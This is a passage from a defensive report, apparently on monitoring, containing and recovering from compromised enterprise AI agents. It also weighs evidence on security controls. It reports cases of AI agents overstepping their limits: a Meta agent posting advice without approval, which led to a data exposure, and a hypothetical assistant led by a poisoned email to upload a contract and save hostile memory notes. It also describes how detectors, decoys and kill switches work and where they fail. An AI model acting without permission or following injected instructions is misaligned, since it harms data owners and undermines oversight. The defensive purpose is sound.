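Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how well 15 such detectors work. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, to produce results that were certain to be harmless, then added known attacks to them. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A third test, BIPIA, contains attacks hidden in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. The detection rates below are for settings that allow 1% false alarms.

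| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard does well on BIPIA probably because its developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. At its normal setting, it flagged the harmless message "Password updated." and would have interrupted 60% of legitimate AgentDojo tasks. Across all 15 detectors, the false alarm rate on harmless results ranged from zero to more than 90%. A firm should therefore test a detector on its own agents' tool results before buying it. Liu used only fixed attacks, so the detection rates would probably be lower against an attacker who adapted to the detector.

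### Decoys and canary strings

A decoy has no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists four established kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) adds fake tools to an agent's tool list. The example firm might give its assistant a tool called "export all salaries" that only raises an alert.

Anthropic added a canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters that can be searched for later, to the Slack thread containing its phishing prompt. If the string appeared in an agent's input or output, the team would know that the agent had read the thread. Anthropic does not report whether this happened.

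A canary string shows that text has been passed on, but not that an agent followed instructions in it. An agent that paraphrases the text may also drop the string. Detecting the string requires searching the text that agents read and write, which the default OpenTelemetry export omits. A gateway could search this text as it passes through and log only the matches.

Some older decoys work less well with AI. A canary document may contain a hidden link that alerts the defender when someone opens the file. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) explains that the link tends to fail when an AI service extracts only the plain text.

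Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested whether decoys catch AI attackers. In an early trial, an agent ignored decoys placed around a system and used a real key that the system was leaking. Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the system, with 20 attacks on each:

| Version | Successful thefts | Attackers detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks a real key | 20 | 0 |
| Leak closed | 0 | 0 |
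| Leak replaced with a decoy key | 0 | 19 |

Closing the leak prevented the thefts, and the decoy key helped detect the attackers. Its position mattered because attackers found it exactly where the real key had been. In another trial, however, a legitimate agent took the decoy key even though it already had the correct one, and the system cut it off. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating an agent's use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence. The attackers in these tests ran on small models, so an attacker using a more capable model might recognise the decoy.

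### False alarms

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose the example firm's agents make 200,000 tool calls a day, two of them malicious. A detector catches 90% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. Each day it produces

199,998 × 0.001 ≈ 200 false alerts and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 true ones.

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. If each takes ten minutes to check, the firm needs more than four full-time analysts to find fewer than two attacks a day. Detecting every attack would add only 0.2 true alerts a day, so reducing false alarms would help much more than improving detection.

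A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, which would mean 800 false alerts a day at the example firm. Horizon-Labs, the best detector in Liu's agent tests, flagged 0.7% of harmless τ-bench results, which would mean 1,400 a day. It flagged none of 339 harmless AgentDojo results, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate of almost 1%.

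One remedy is to send flagged calls to a slower second check. If this cleared 95% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the true ones, analysts would see about 10 false alerts and 1.6 true ones a day. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) notes that every false alarm from the first filter still requires a second check. It also warns that a detector may learn the length or position of hostile messages in its training data, and then flag harmless text that shares those features.

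Narrower permissions help because they leave fewer calls worth checking. The firm's assistants send 40,000 messages a day to outsiders, 1,000 of them to new addresses. If the other controls ensure that an attacker can get data out only through a message to a new address, the detector has to examine only those 1,000 messages. It then produces about one false alert and 1.8 true ones, so nearly two-thirds of the alerts are real, with the same detector. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because an attacker might take over a known customer's mailbox.

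Limiting an assistant to the documents its user needs also makes misuse easier to detect. If the user doesn't need payroll records, an attempt to open them produces a refusal, whereas an assistant with access to every document would leave only an ordinary access record. A single refusal may be a mistake, but 50 in a minute from an assistant that is rarely refused would justify an immediate alert.

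### Activity that logs can miss

An attack that uses only permitted tool calls may still be detectable from their order. *TraceAegis* (2025) looks for unusual sequences of calls in the gateway's logs, such as an invoice agent opening personnel files before making a payment. An attack that follows the agent's usual sequence and changes only an account number would be much harder to find this way.

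Endpoint security software detects Claude Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and cannot inspect its contents. Anthropic's engineers offered exported event logs as a partial remedy but conceded that retrieving them afterwards was not live monitoring. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* now describes a real-time stream of prompts, tool calls and errors, but the security software still cannot inspect the virtual machine itself. The firm should therefore compare the stream with logs from a proxy outside the virtual machine.

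Audit logs can also have gaps. In July 2025, a researcher at the security company Pistachio asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, and the audit log did not show that Copilot had opened the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that Microsoft scheduled a full fix for 17 August but did not plan to notify customers. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the same request, repeated after the fix, did log the file. Records from before the fix may still be incomplete.

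Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found that Microsoft's tool for building agents did not record four kinds of administrative change. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, turned off its conversation logs and extracted its data anonymously. Microsoft had fixed all four gaps by October 2025, but Knowles later found that the tool recorded changes to the login requirement and conversation logging inconsistently. The problem remained in March 2026, when Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce it.

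Vendors sometimes close logging gaps, so old advice can be wrong. In July 2026 Clinton warned that Cowork activity was missing from Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives firms access to records for audits and legal searches. The following month, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a trial version that includes Cowork activity. The trial excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions run through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services.

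A firm can check its logging coverage by having an agent open a test file, attempt a forbidden upload and change a setting. All three actions should appear in the SIEM. The firm should repeat the test after updates and set an alert for when a busy agent's logs stop.

### Prompt logs and employee privacy

Prompt text can be valuable in an investigation. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, it would have shown that the theft began with instructions the employee had pasted in. But employees also mention illnesses, pay disputes and clients in their prompts, and sometimes paste in passwords. Copying every prompt to the SIEM creates another store of secrets, like the chat database that CodeWall reached at McKinsey.

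The usual logging defaults now favour privacy. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes message text optional, and Claude Code and current versions of Cowork leave it out unless an administrator turns it on. Some older versions of Anthropic's desktop app send text, so a firm should check its settings before starting the export. Anthropic also notes that Cowork's logs always include the paths of folders that users connect, and a folder name such as "Redundancies 2027" could reveal a good deal even without prompt text.

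According to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, Microsoft's main audit log deliberately contains only details about each Copilot exchange, not its text. Investigators get the text through eDiscovery, a separate tool for legal and compliance searches. A SIEM analyst can therefore see that Copilot opened a confidential file without reading what the employee asked.

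The example firm could keep basic records of every call for a year, including the document's ID and the destination. It could store the full text separately, require a second person's approval to read it, and delete it after seven days unless an alert had flagged the call. The store would then hold the text of about 1.4 million recent calls, plus roughly 18,000 flagged ones if the firm kept those for 90 days. Keeping the full text of every call for 90 days would mean storing 18 million. If the detector misses an attack and nobody notices it within a week, however, investigators will have to work from the basic records.

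## Stopping an agent, revoking its access and recovering

By the time an analyst sees the alert for task 481, the contract has already left the example firm. The responders cannot undo that, but they can stop the assistant from sending anything else, find out what else it did and prevent the same email from causing a second leak. OpenAI divides this work into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. It also treats a failure as an incident if the failure could plausibly have had an unauthorised effect, so the assistant's blocked attempt to email the contract would have deserved a review even without the upload.

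### The order of response

For task 481, the responders would work through six steps:

1. **Stop the run.** They freeze the task and anything it has started, copy the sandbox and the assistant's memory as evidence, and then end the task. Otherwise the files could disappear with the sandbox.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** These include the task token and every credential the assistant obtained with it.
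3. **Disable the affected tool.** The firm switches off uploads for all its assistants, because other buyers may have received the same email.
4. **Check downstream work.** The responders look for agents, scheduled jobs and people that received anything from the task, and establish exactly what left the firm.
5. **Repair changed data.** They compare each record the task altered with its earlier version and reverse the harmful changes.
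6. **Clear poisoned memory.** Only then does the assistant restart.

Stopping, revoking and disabling should take minutes, and two people can stop the agent and revoke its access at the same time. If an attacker is using a stolen token, as in the Salesloft Drift thefts, revocation comes first, because there may be no agent run to stop.

OpenAI advises responders to revoke the narrowest affected authority so that other useful work can continue. They should then verify that downstream work is contained. In this case, the firm can ask the storage provider to freeze the account that received the contract, but it should assume that someone has read the contract.

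Repairs should be narrow too, because restoring the whole customer database to its state at 09:14 would erase everyone else's work since then. The firm also needs backups that no agent's credentials can delete, since PocketOS lost its backups along with its database.

### Why stopping and revoking are separate

OpenAI warns that ending a task might not invalidate a token already issued to another service, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. Suppose an assistant receives a token valid for 15 minutes at 10:00, an attacker copies it at 10:01 and the responders stop the run at 10:02. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, and don't check with the issuer whether it has been revoked. At such a service, the attacker could keep reading documents until 10:15. With no limit on reads, an attacker reading ten documents a second could read 7,800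 in those 13 minutes.

Revoking the assistant's credential at 10:02 may not stop a large export it requested from the customer database at 10:01. If the database checked the credential only when it accepted the request, the export will continue unless someone cancels the job in the database itself.

| Response | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the run | New decisions and tool calls by that run | Use of copied tokens; jobs already running elsewhere |
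| Stop issuing credentials | New and renewed access | Use of credentials that have not expired |
| Revoke issued credentials | New requests, at services that check for revocation | Jobs that a service has already accepted |
| Cancel accepted jobs | The rest of the export or change | Use of data that has already left |

Short-lived credentials reduce the first two gaps, but the firm still has to find out how quickly each of its services acts on a revocation.

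### Clearing memory before a restart

A fresh run with new credentials can repeat the attack if the old run saved a hostile instruction. For example, task 481 might have left a note to send copies of new contracts to the supplier's "archive" at the attacker's address. OpenAI lists memory poisoning among the failures to test for and recommends isolating and reviewing saved context, but gives no clean-up procedure.

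The clean-up is easiest if every note records which task wrote it and what material it came from. The firm can then delete the notes from task 481, and then any notes, including summaries, that later tasks derived from them.

If the notes have no such records, the firm can restore the memory from an earlier copy, but will lose legitimate notes made since. The copy must date from before the assistant first read the hostile email. If the assistant read it on Friday and the alert came on Tuesday, Monday's copy may already contain the bad note.

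The email is still in the buyer's mailbox and the search index, so the assistant could read it the next time the buyer asks for a summary. The firm should remove the email from every mailbox and index, keeping one copy for investigators. The firm can then add the attack to its regular tests. Before reconnecting the real systems, it can also try the original request on the restarted assistant with invented data.

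### Graded off switches

A firm may hesitate to act if its only option is to switch everything off. According to Clinton, Claude Cowork administrators can disable write operations on one connector, withdraw access from particular groups of employees, or use a single toggle to disable connectors for every user, including in active sessions. He recommends planning for all three before an incident.

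The example firm could add a switch for a single task and one for a whole connector:

| Switch | When to use it | What employees lose |
|---|---|---|
| One task | One run misbehaves | That piece of work |
| One action on one connector | Other agents could misuse the same action | Uploads, for example, but not reading |
| One connector | The connector itself may be hostile | Customer lookups |
| One group | An attack has targeted one department | That department's agents |
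| Every connector | The attack is spreading or nobody knows its cause | All agent access to connected business systems |

Disabling a connector may leave its tokens valid, so the firm should check whether a copied token still works afterwards. The agent may also keep its access to local files, such as a laptop folder that a Cowork user has shared, because it doesn't reach them through the connector.

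The employee on call should be able to use any of these switches without waiting for a manager. Restarting can require more authority, because a mistaken restart may let the attack resume. OpenAI recommends writing down, for each deployment, who responds, how to stop unsafe work and what must happen before work resumes.

### Meta's March 2026 incident

None of these switches can reverse a change a person has made on an agent's advice. Mann first reported such a case at Meta in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, and Meta confirmed it. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), an employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. Without approval, the agent posted on the forum an answer meant only for the engineer.

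The advice was wrong. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that the employee who had asked the question acted on the advice. As a result, Meta employees could see company and user data they were not authorised to view. The exposure lasted almost two hours according to The Verge, and more than two according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

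Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. These statements don't show how many employees opened the data, and the lack of evidence is reassuring only if Meta's access logs were complete.

Clayton also stressed that the agent only posted an answer, that the employee knew it came from a bot and that further checks would have avoided the incident. A human colleague could have given the same bad advice, but the agent also published its answer without permission, so the engineer had no chance to review it first. Meta could have required approval for the agent's post, a second person's review of the change that exposed the data, or both.

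Stopping the agent would not have ended the exposure, because the agent had already acted and someone still had to find and reverse the employee's change. Responders who check downstream work should therefore correct or remove anything the agent has posted, and ask the people who read it whether they acted on it. A similar mistake at the example firm would also let the AI assistants read more, since they use their employees' permissions.

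### How fast a firm has to respond

The 67-day average for containing an insider incident, which Clinton cites, comes from Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026). That average is for 2025, down from 81 days in 2024. Organisations contained only 13% of incidents in less than 30 days. The study covered 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. Careless employees caused 53% of them, malicious insiders 27% and thieves using stolen credentials 20%. DTEX, which sponsored the study, sells products for managing insider risk.

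OpenAI gives a far shorter time for stopping its own research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company included the system in its wider account of safety measures, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, later that month. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), explains how it works:

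1. A monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of the job to stop.
2. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as terminated, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that temporarily stores earlier permission decisions. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate. The system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, but customer-facing services have separate shutdown procedures.

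OpenAI's figure is the maximum delay between a decision and the end of a model's output, excluding the time needed to notice a problem, revoke credentials and repair damage. Refusing a job's next request for output may not stop a command that is already running. Ponemon's figure is the average time to contain a whole incident, and most of the incidents involved careless or malicious people. Clinton uses Ponemon's figure to argue that a response measured in days is too slow for agents, which is reasonable, but the study does not show how long firms take to contain an agent.

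The table below shows the example firm's exposure when an attacker has misled a typical employee's assistant and can read 10 documents a second. The last column assumes the limit of 100 reads per credential, with a new credential every 15 minutes.

| Time until the reading stops | Before the permissions clean-up | After the clean-up | After the clean-up, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 350 | 350 | 100 |
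| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 2 hours | 72,000 | 8,000 | 800 |
| About 11 hours | 400,000 | 8,000 | 4,500 |

If 2% of documents are sensitive, an attacker before the clean-up would get about 60 sensitive documents if the response took five minutes and about 1,440 if it took two hours. After the clean-up, the attacker would have everything in just over 13 minutes, so without the limit on reads, responding in two hours would be no better than responding in 11.

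A fast halt is of little use if people take too long to order it. Suppose the alert arrives after 4 minutes, an analyst takes 20 minutes to decide and the halt takes 35 seconds. Before the clean-up, the attacker could read

(240 + 1,200 + 35) × 10 = 14,750 documents.

Only 350 of these would be due to the halt itself. Cutting the analyst's decision from 20 minutes to 2 would save 10,800.

### A drill with a compromised connector

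OpenAI recommends response drills before a firm gives agents broad autonomy, including one with a compromised capability and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The example firm could combine them in a test system with invented records and the same alerts, credentials and switches as the live one:

1. The organiser replaces the customer-lookup connector with a hostile copy. It returns a record containing instructions to upload a file to an outside storage account, which the firm secretly owns.
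2. If the assistant ignores the instructions, a script makes the upload request instead, because the aim is to test the response.
3. The organiser blocks the upload in some drills and lets it through in others, so that the responders have to find out whether the file left.
4. The organiser also copies a token, starts a background export, alters ten records and plants a hostile note in the assistant's memory.
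5. The responders know that a drill will take place that month but not when.

The pass marks below are starting values for the example firm. They assume the firm will tolerate losing at most 3,000 documents, which allows five minutes from the first hostile call to the last read.

| What to record | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time from the first hostile call to the alert | 2 minutes |
| Time from the alert to the decision to stop | 2 minutes |
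| Time from the decision to the run's last tool call | 1 minute |
| Time from the decision to the last successful use of the copied token | 1 minute |
| Time from the decision until the connector is off for everyone | 5 minutes |
| Time from the decision to the end of the background export | 5 minutes |
| Whether the file left the firm | Correct answer within 1 hour |
| Repair of the ten altered records | All correct within 4 hours, with no legitimate edits lost |
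| Removal of the planted note | Note gone before the restart, and no uploads in 20 repeat requests |
| Time until staff can look up customers another way | 30 minutes |

The team is most likely to fail on the copied token, because it can stop the run within a minute and still leave the token valid for another ten minutes. The 20 repeat requests are a weak test by themselves, because even if none causes an upload, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The responders therefore also need to search the memory for the note.

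If a provider runs the agent, the drill should include asking the provider to stop a test run and recording how long that takes. At least one drill should take place at night, when fewer people are available to make the decision.

### Automatic shutdown and false stops

Automatic shutdown removes the wait for a human decision, but it also acts on false alarms. OpenAI recommends automating only containment actions that the firm has approved beforehand and whose effects are clearly bounded. People should keep control of serious or ambiguous cases.

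The example firm's detector, which checks every tool call, produces about 200 false alerts a day. If each one stopped a single task, the average employee would lose one task every ten days, which may be tolerable. But in an eight-hour day, a false alert would arrive about every 2.4 minutes, so if each one disabled a shared connector for ten minutes while someone investigated, the connector would almost never work.

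The firm could therefore let one alert pause a task, but require stronger evidence before software disables a connector for everyone. Some events are clear enough to justify an immediate stop. For example, OpenAI's training jobs have no internet access. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

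For less certain alerts, a firm can set a deadline for staff to review them, so that an unanswered alert doesn't leave a process running indefinitely. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process if its staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. But 30 minutes would be too long for the example firm's assistant, which could read 18,000 documents in that time. The firm could instead pause the task immediately and use the 30 minutes to decide whether to resume it.

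A sudden stop can also cause errors. If an invoice agent stops after making a payment but before recording it, the next run may pay again. The payment system can prevent this by giving each invoice a unique reference and refusing a second payment with the same one.

The firm also has to decide what happens when the shutdown system fails. Control Room refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. This is safer than letting the jobs run without a way to stop them, but a business that copied the design could lose its invoice processing and customer support because of a fault in a security tool. An attacker might also cause stops by sending emails that set off the detector.

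Employees therefore need a way to do essential work that does not depend on the failed component. A second assistant would not help if it used the same compromised connector. Suppose agents process 400 invoices a day and a firm has two trained clerks who can each process 50. The clerks could handle only a quarter of the work, so the firm should decide in advance which payments they would make first. They should also process a few invoices by hand each month to stay in practice.

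## Evidence that these measures reduce breaches and losses

All of these controls take staff time and some block useful work, so a firm needs to know how much they help. Tests of single controls have had fairly clear results. There is much less evidence on whether firms that adopt them have fewer breaches or smaller losses, and most of it comes from ordinary IT rather than generative AI.

### Insurance claims

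Insurers and brokers can compare the security a firm reports having with the claims it later makes. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* is a 2023 study of this kind by a large insurance broker and consultancy. Its analysts matched organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021, including reported incidents that led to no insured loss. For each control they calculated

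signal strength = P(claim | firm lacks the control) ÷ P(claim | firm has the control),

where P is a probability. A value of 2 means that firms without the control were twice as likely to make a claim.

| Control | Signal strength | Firms that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings and restores them (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% |
| Management of administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% |
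| Monitoring with a SIEM and set alert thresholds | 2.19 | 88% |
| Patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |

Managing administrator rights is the closest of these to least privilege, and its ratio of 2.92 is encouraging. The ratio for hardening is larger but less reliable, because only 4% of firms lacked hardening. If the data covered 1,000 firms and 2% of those with hardening made a claim, there would be 19 claims from those 960 firms and four or five from the other 40. Two fewer claims in the smaller group would cut the ratio from 5.6 to about 3.

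The analysts also looked at each control separately, but these results should be read with caution because a firm that manages administrator rights well probably does many other things well. Marsh McLennan warns against multiplying the three highest values in the study, which would imply a 36-fold reduction in claims. Requiring multi-factor login for administrators had a signal strength of 0.85, which taken literally means that it made a claim 18% more likely. Marsh McLennan interprets this as no discernible effect. Firms that face more attacks may also be quicker to adopt the requirement. Firms that required multi-factor login for administrators, remote access and critical data together had a higher value, 1.44.

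The study is more fundamentally limited as evidence for assuming a breach because it measured how often claims occurred, not how large they were. Marsh McLennan deliberately left out controls that mainly affect severity, such as backups and response planning, which are the controls that matter most once an attacker is inside.

Marsh McLennan's 2025 update did include response planning. It covered thousands of organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* gives three effect sizes:

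- Firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event.
- Each additional 25% of laptops and workstations with endpoint detection software went with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. Four such steps, from no coverage to full coverage, would imply a 34% reduction.
- Firms whose multi-factor login could resist phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with weaker versions.

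The 13% for rehearsals is a ratio of only about 1.15 on the scale of the 2023 study. A link between rehearsals and fewer breaches is also odd, since the response being rehearsed starts after an attacker has got in. Marsh McLennan suggests that exercises encourage firms to improve their other controls. Alternatively, a quick response may stop a small intrusion from becoming a material event, which is the aim of assuming a breach. Or well-run firms may be more likely to hold rehearsals.

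### Segmentation and zero-trust programmes

Network segmentation is not among the ten strongest controls in the 2023 study. *Billions at stake*, an article by the law firm Reed Smith, gives a rough figure for industrial systems such as factories and power plants. Analysts mapped past insurance claims to five recommended controls and estimated how much each would reduce risk. The estimate was 17.09% for a "defensible architecture", which includes segmentation, compared with 18.46% for an incident response plan and 16.47% for network monitoring. The method does not justify two decimal places, and a factory's control system has little in common with an AI assistant that reads office email.

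The most ambitious estimate for zero trust as a whole comes from Zscaler, which sells it. For Zscaler's *How Much Cyber Loss Can Be Prevented By Using Zero Trust Solutions?* (2025), analysts at Marsh McLennan searched descriptions of hundreds of thousands of incidents from January 2017 to October 2023 for keywords indicating attacks that zero trust should stop and attacks it would not. They classed up to 31% of incidents as preventable and 23% as not preventable. The other 46% had too little detail to classify.

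The analysts did not compare firms that had zero trust with firms that lacked it. The 31% figure therefore relies on the untested assumption that zero trust stops the attacks it is supposed to stop. Zscaler still concludes that organisations with properly implemented zero trust "tend to have fewer cyber incidents". The true maximum could be higher than 31%, because some of the unclassified incidents may also have been preventable. In its press release, Zscaler (2025) adds the condition that firms also follow other good security practices.

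The share of incidents that zero trust could have prevented was negligible for firms with revenue below $50 million and reached 60% in 2023 for those above $100 billion. Zero trust may do more for large firms, but their incidents may also have been described in more detail, with more of the keywords used to identify preventable incidents. Zscaler's estimate of $2.3 billion in avoidable insured losses a year is 31% of a $7.5 billion total. Zscaler therefore assumes that preventable incidents cost as much as the others.

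NIST and its industry partners built 19 example zero-trust systems for the practice guide SP 1800-35. The examples show that firms can build such systems and are useful to a firm choosing products, but NIST did not measure whether firms that run them have fewer breaches.

### Incident-response data

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. The results support the premise that some attackers will get in and stay unnoticed for a while. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days in cases of espionage and of North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of investigations, up from 43%.

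Attackers also now move faster once they are inside. In 2022 the group that broke in typically took more than eight hours to hand its access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. By 2025 the median time was 22 seconds, which leaves no time for a person to step in. But one type of malware stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. The example firm plans to keep basic records of its agents' tool calls for a year, so it could lose the records of how such an intrusion began before it discovers the intrusion.

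Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes most successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Agents have become more capable and more common since then, so his judgement may not hold for 2026. His view is still a good reason not to neglect ordinary security while working on agents.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. More than 22,000 were breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. Attackers most often got in by exploiting a software flaw (31%), while abuse of credentials accounted for 13%. Third parties played a part in 48% of breaches, up 60% from the year before. This matters for AI because connectors often add another third party.

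Mandiant and Verizon both study incidents, so their data leave out firms that had none. If 60% of victims had an unsegmented network, for example, a reader would still need the same figure for unharmed firms to judge whether segmentation helps. A firm can use these reports to decide which attacks to plan for, but not to work out how much a control would lower its own risk.

### Surveys of firms that use AI

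The largest reported effect for AI comes from Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026). Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to computer infrastructure, commissioned telephone interviews with 205 security and infrastructure leaders in December 2025. Of the firms whose AI systems had too much access, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that gave AI only the access it needed.

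An incident could be one that the firm merely suspected. Over the whole sample, 35% of firms had a confirmed AI-related incident and another 24% suspected one. The meaning of too much access is also loose. Teleport defines it as more than the AI needs, but its interviewers asked whether AI had more access than a person doing the same job, and 70% of firms answered yes. These seem to be the same firms, because

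0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% ≈ 58%,

which is almost exactly the overall rate of 59%. If so, a firm could qualify as least-privileged by giving its AI the same excessive access as its staff.

The least-privileged group would then contain about 61 firms, around ten of which had an incident. With so few firms, the true rate could be from 9% to 28%, but that is still far below 76%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Other differences between the two groups could explain it, but Teleport ignores them in its marketing. Teleport (2026) announced that over-privileged AI systems "drive" higher incident rates, and Pitts (2026) wrote in *2026 Research*, on the company's blog, that least privilege can reduce those rates by up to 4.5 times.

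IBM's annual breach-cost study, which the Ponemon Institute conducts, has a similar problem. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports this year's results from 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a breach. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) examines the study's methods and notes that IBM sells the identity, encryption and automation products that the findings favour.

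Of the 602 organisations, 21% had a security incident involving an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The previous year's figures, from IBM (2025), were 13% and 97%. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other organisations had such controls. ComplexDiscovery reports that only 40% of the whole sample applied any access controls to AI models and data. If "proper" and "any" meant the same thing, 32% of organisations without controls would have had an AI incident, compared with 4% of those with them, a ratio of nearly eight. But "proper" is probably a stricter standard, and if 80% of the sample failed to meet it, the ratio would be only about three. An organisation that has just had an incident is also more likely to judge its own controls inadequate, which would inflate the ratio.

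The IBM study's cost figures are more modest. Breaches at organisations with identity and access management cost $225,622 less than the average of $4.99 million, a difference of 4.5%. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost an average of $5.65 million, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones. Faster containment may well save money, but large and complicated breaches also take longer to resolve. IBM's costs are estimates rather than figures from financial records, the sample is not random, and the study measures each factor in isolation.

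Saviynt, which sells identity-management software, surveyed 235 security and IT leaders at US and UK organisations with at least 5,000 employees for its *2026 CISO AI Risk Report* (2026). Only 5% felt prepared to contain a compromised AI agent. This much-quoted figure measures confidence, because nobody tested whether the respondents could contain one. Okta, another identity vendor, asked a different question for its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), and 46% of security chiefs were confident that they could centrally control what agents access. A firm would learn more about its own ability from a single drill with a compromised connector than from either survey.

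Saviynt also reports that 86% of respondents lack access policies for AI or do not enforce them. That total includes 36% with partial policies and 8% who did not know.

The reported rate of AI incidents depends mostly on what each survey counted:

- Saviynt found that 33% of organisations had an incident or a contained near-miss within a year.
- Teleport's 59% includes suspected incidents but has no category for near-misses.
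- FusionAuth, which sells login software, found that 65% of its respondents had a confirmed incident related to AI identity within a year, as reported in *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* (2026).
- More than half of organisations had agents that exceeded their intended scope, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a press release from a non-profit body.
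- Security Boulevard's *Vorlon Survey* (2026) gives a figure of 99%, but this counts any security incident in 2025 involving either AI or online business software, which Vorlon sells products to protect.

### Why the ratio may mislead

Firms that use AI heavily have more opportunities for something to go wrong. They may also be more likely to give AI broad access, because they ask it to do more. Heavy use could therefore produce a ratio like Teleport's even if broad access had no effect.

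In a hypothetical group of 200 firms, 80% of heavy AI users and 10% of light users have an incident, regardless of how much access they allow. If the firms are otherwise alike, but most of the over-privileged ones are heavy users and the rest are not, the over-privileged firms will have more incidents even though access has no effect.

| Group | Heavy users | Their incidents | Light users | Their incidents | Incident rate |
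|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 over-privileged firms | 90 | 72 | 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 100 least-privileged firms | 10 | 8 | 90 | 9 | 17% |

The over-privileged firms have 4.3 times as many incidents. But among heavy users, the incident rate is 80% whether or not the firm is over-privileged, which shows that restricting the over-privileged firms' AI would not prevent any of their incidents.

The example works only with extreme numbers, though. Heavy use could explain the whole 4.5-fold gap only if it were at least 4.5 times as common among the over-privileged firms and also made an incident at least 4.5 times as likely. If heavy users made up 70% of the over-privileged firms and 30% of the others, the example's incident rates would produce 59% and 31%, a ratio of only 1.9. Heavier use probably explains part of Teleport's result but not all of it.

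Teleport accepts this kind of explanation elsewhere in its report. Financial firms had the highest incident rate, at 84%, which Teleport attributes to their being further ahead in adopting AI. Firms that were confident in their AI deployments had a rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest, and Pitts suggests this is because the confident firms have built more complex agent systems. Teleport says that access predicted incidents better than industry, maturity or confidence did, but it compared these predictors one at a time rather than comparing firms that differed only in access.

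General competence is another possible explanation. A well-run security team may restrict access, patch promptly and train staff, and any of these could account for the difference. Digiworld News' *Leaders in secure infrastructure access reduce the annual cost of security incidents* (2024) reports an even larger ratio from an earlier Teleport survey on infrastructure access in general, in which "leaders" in secure access had six times fewer incidents than "novices".

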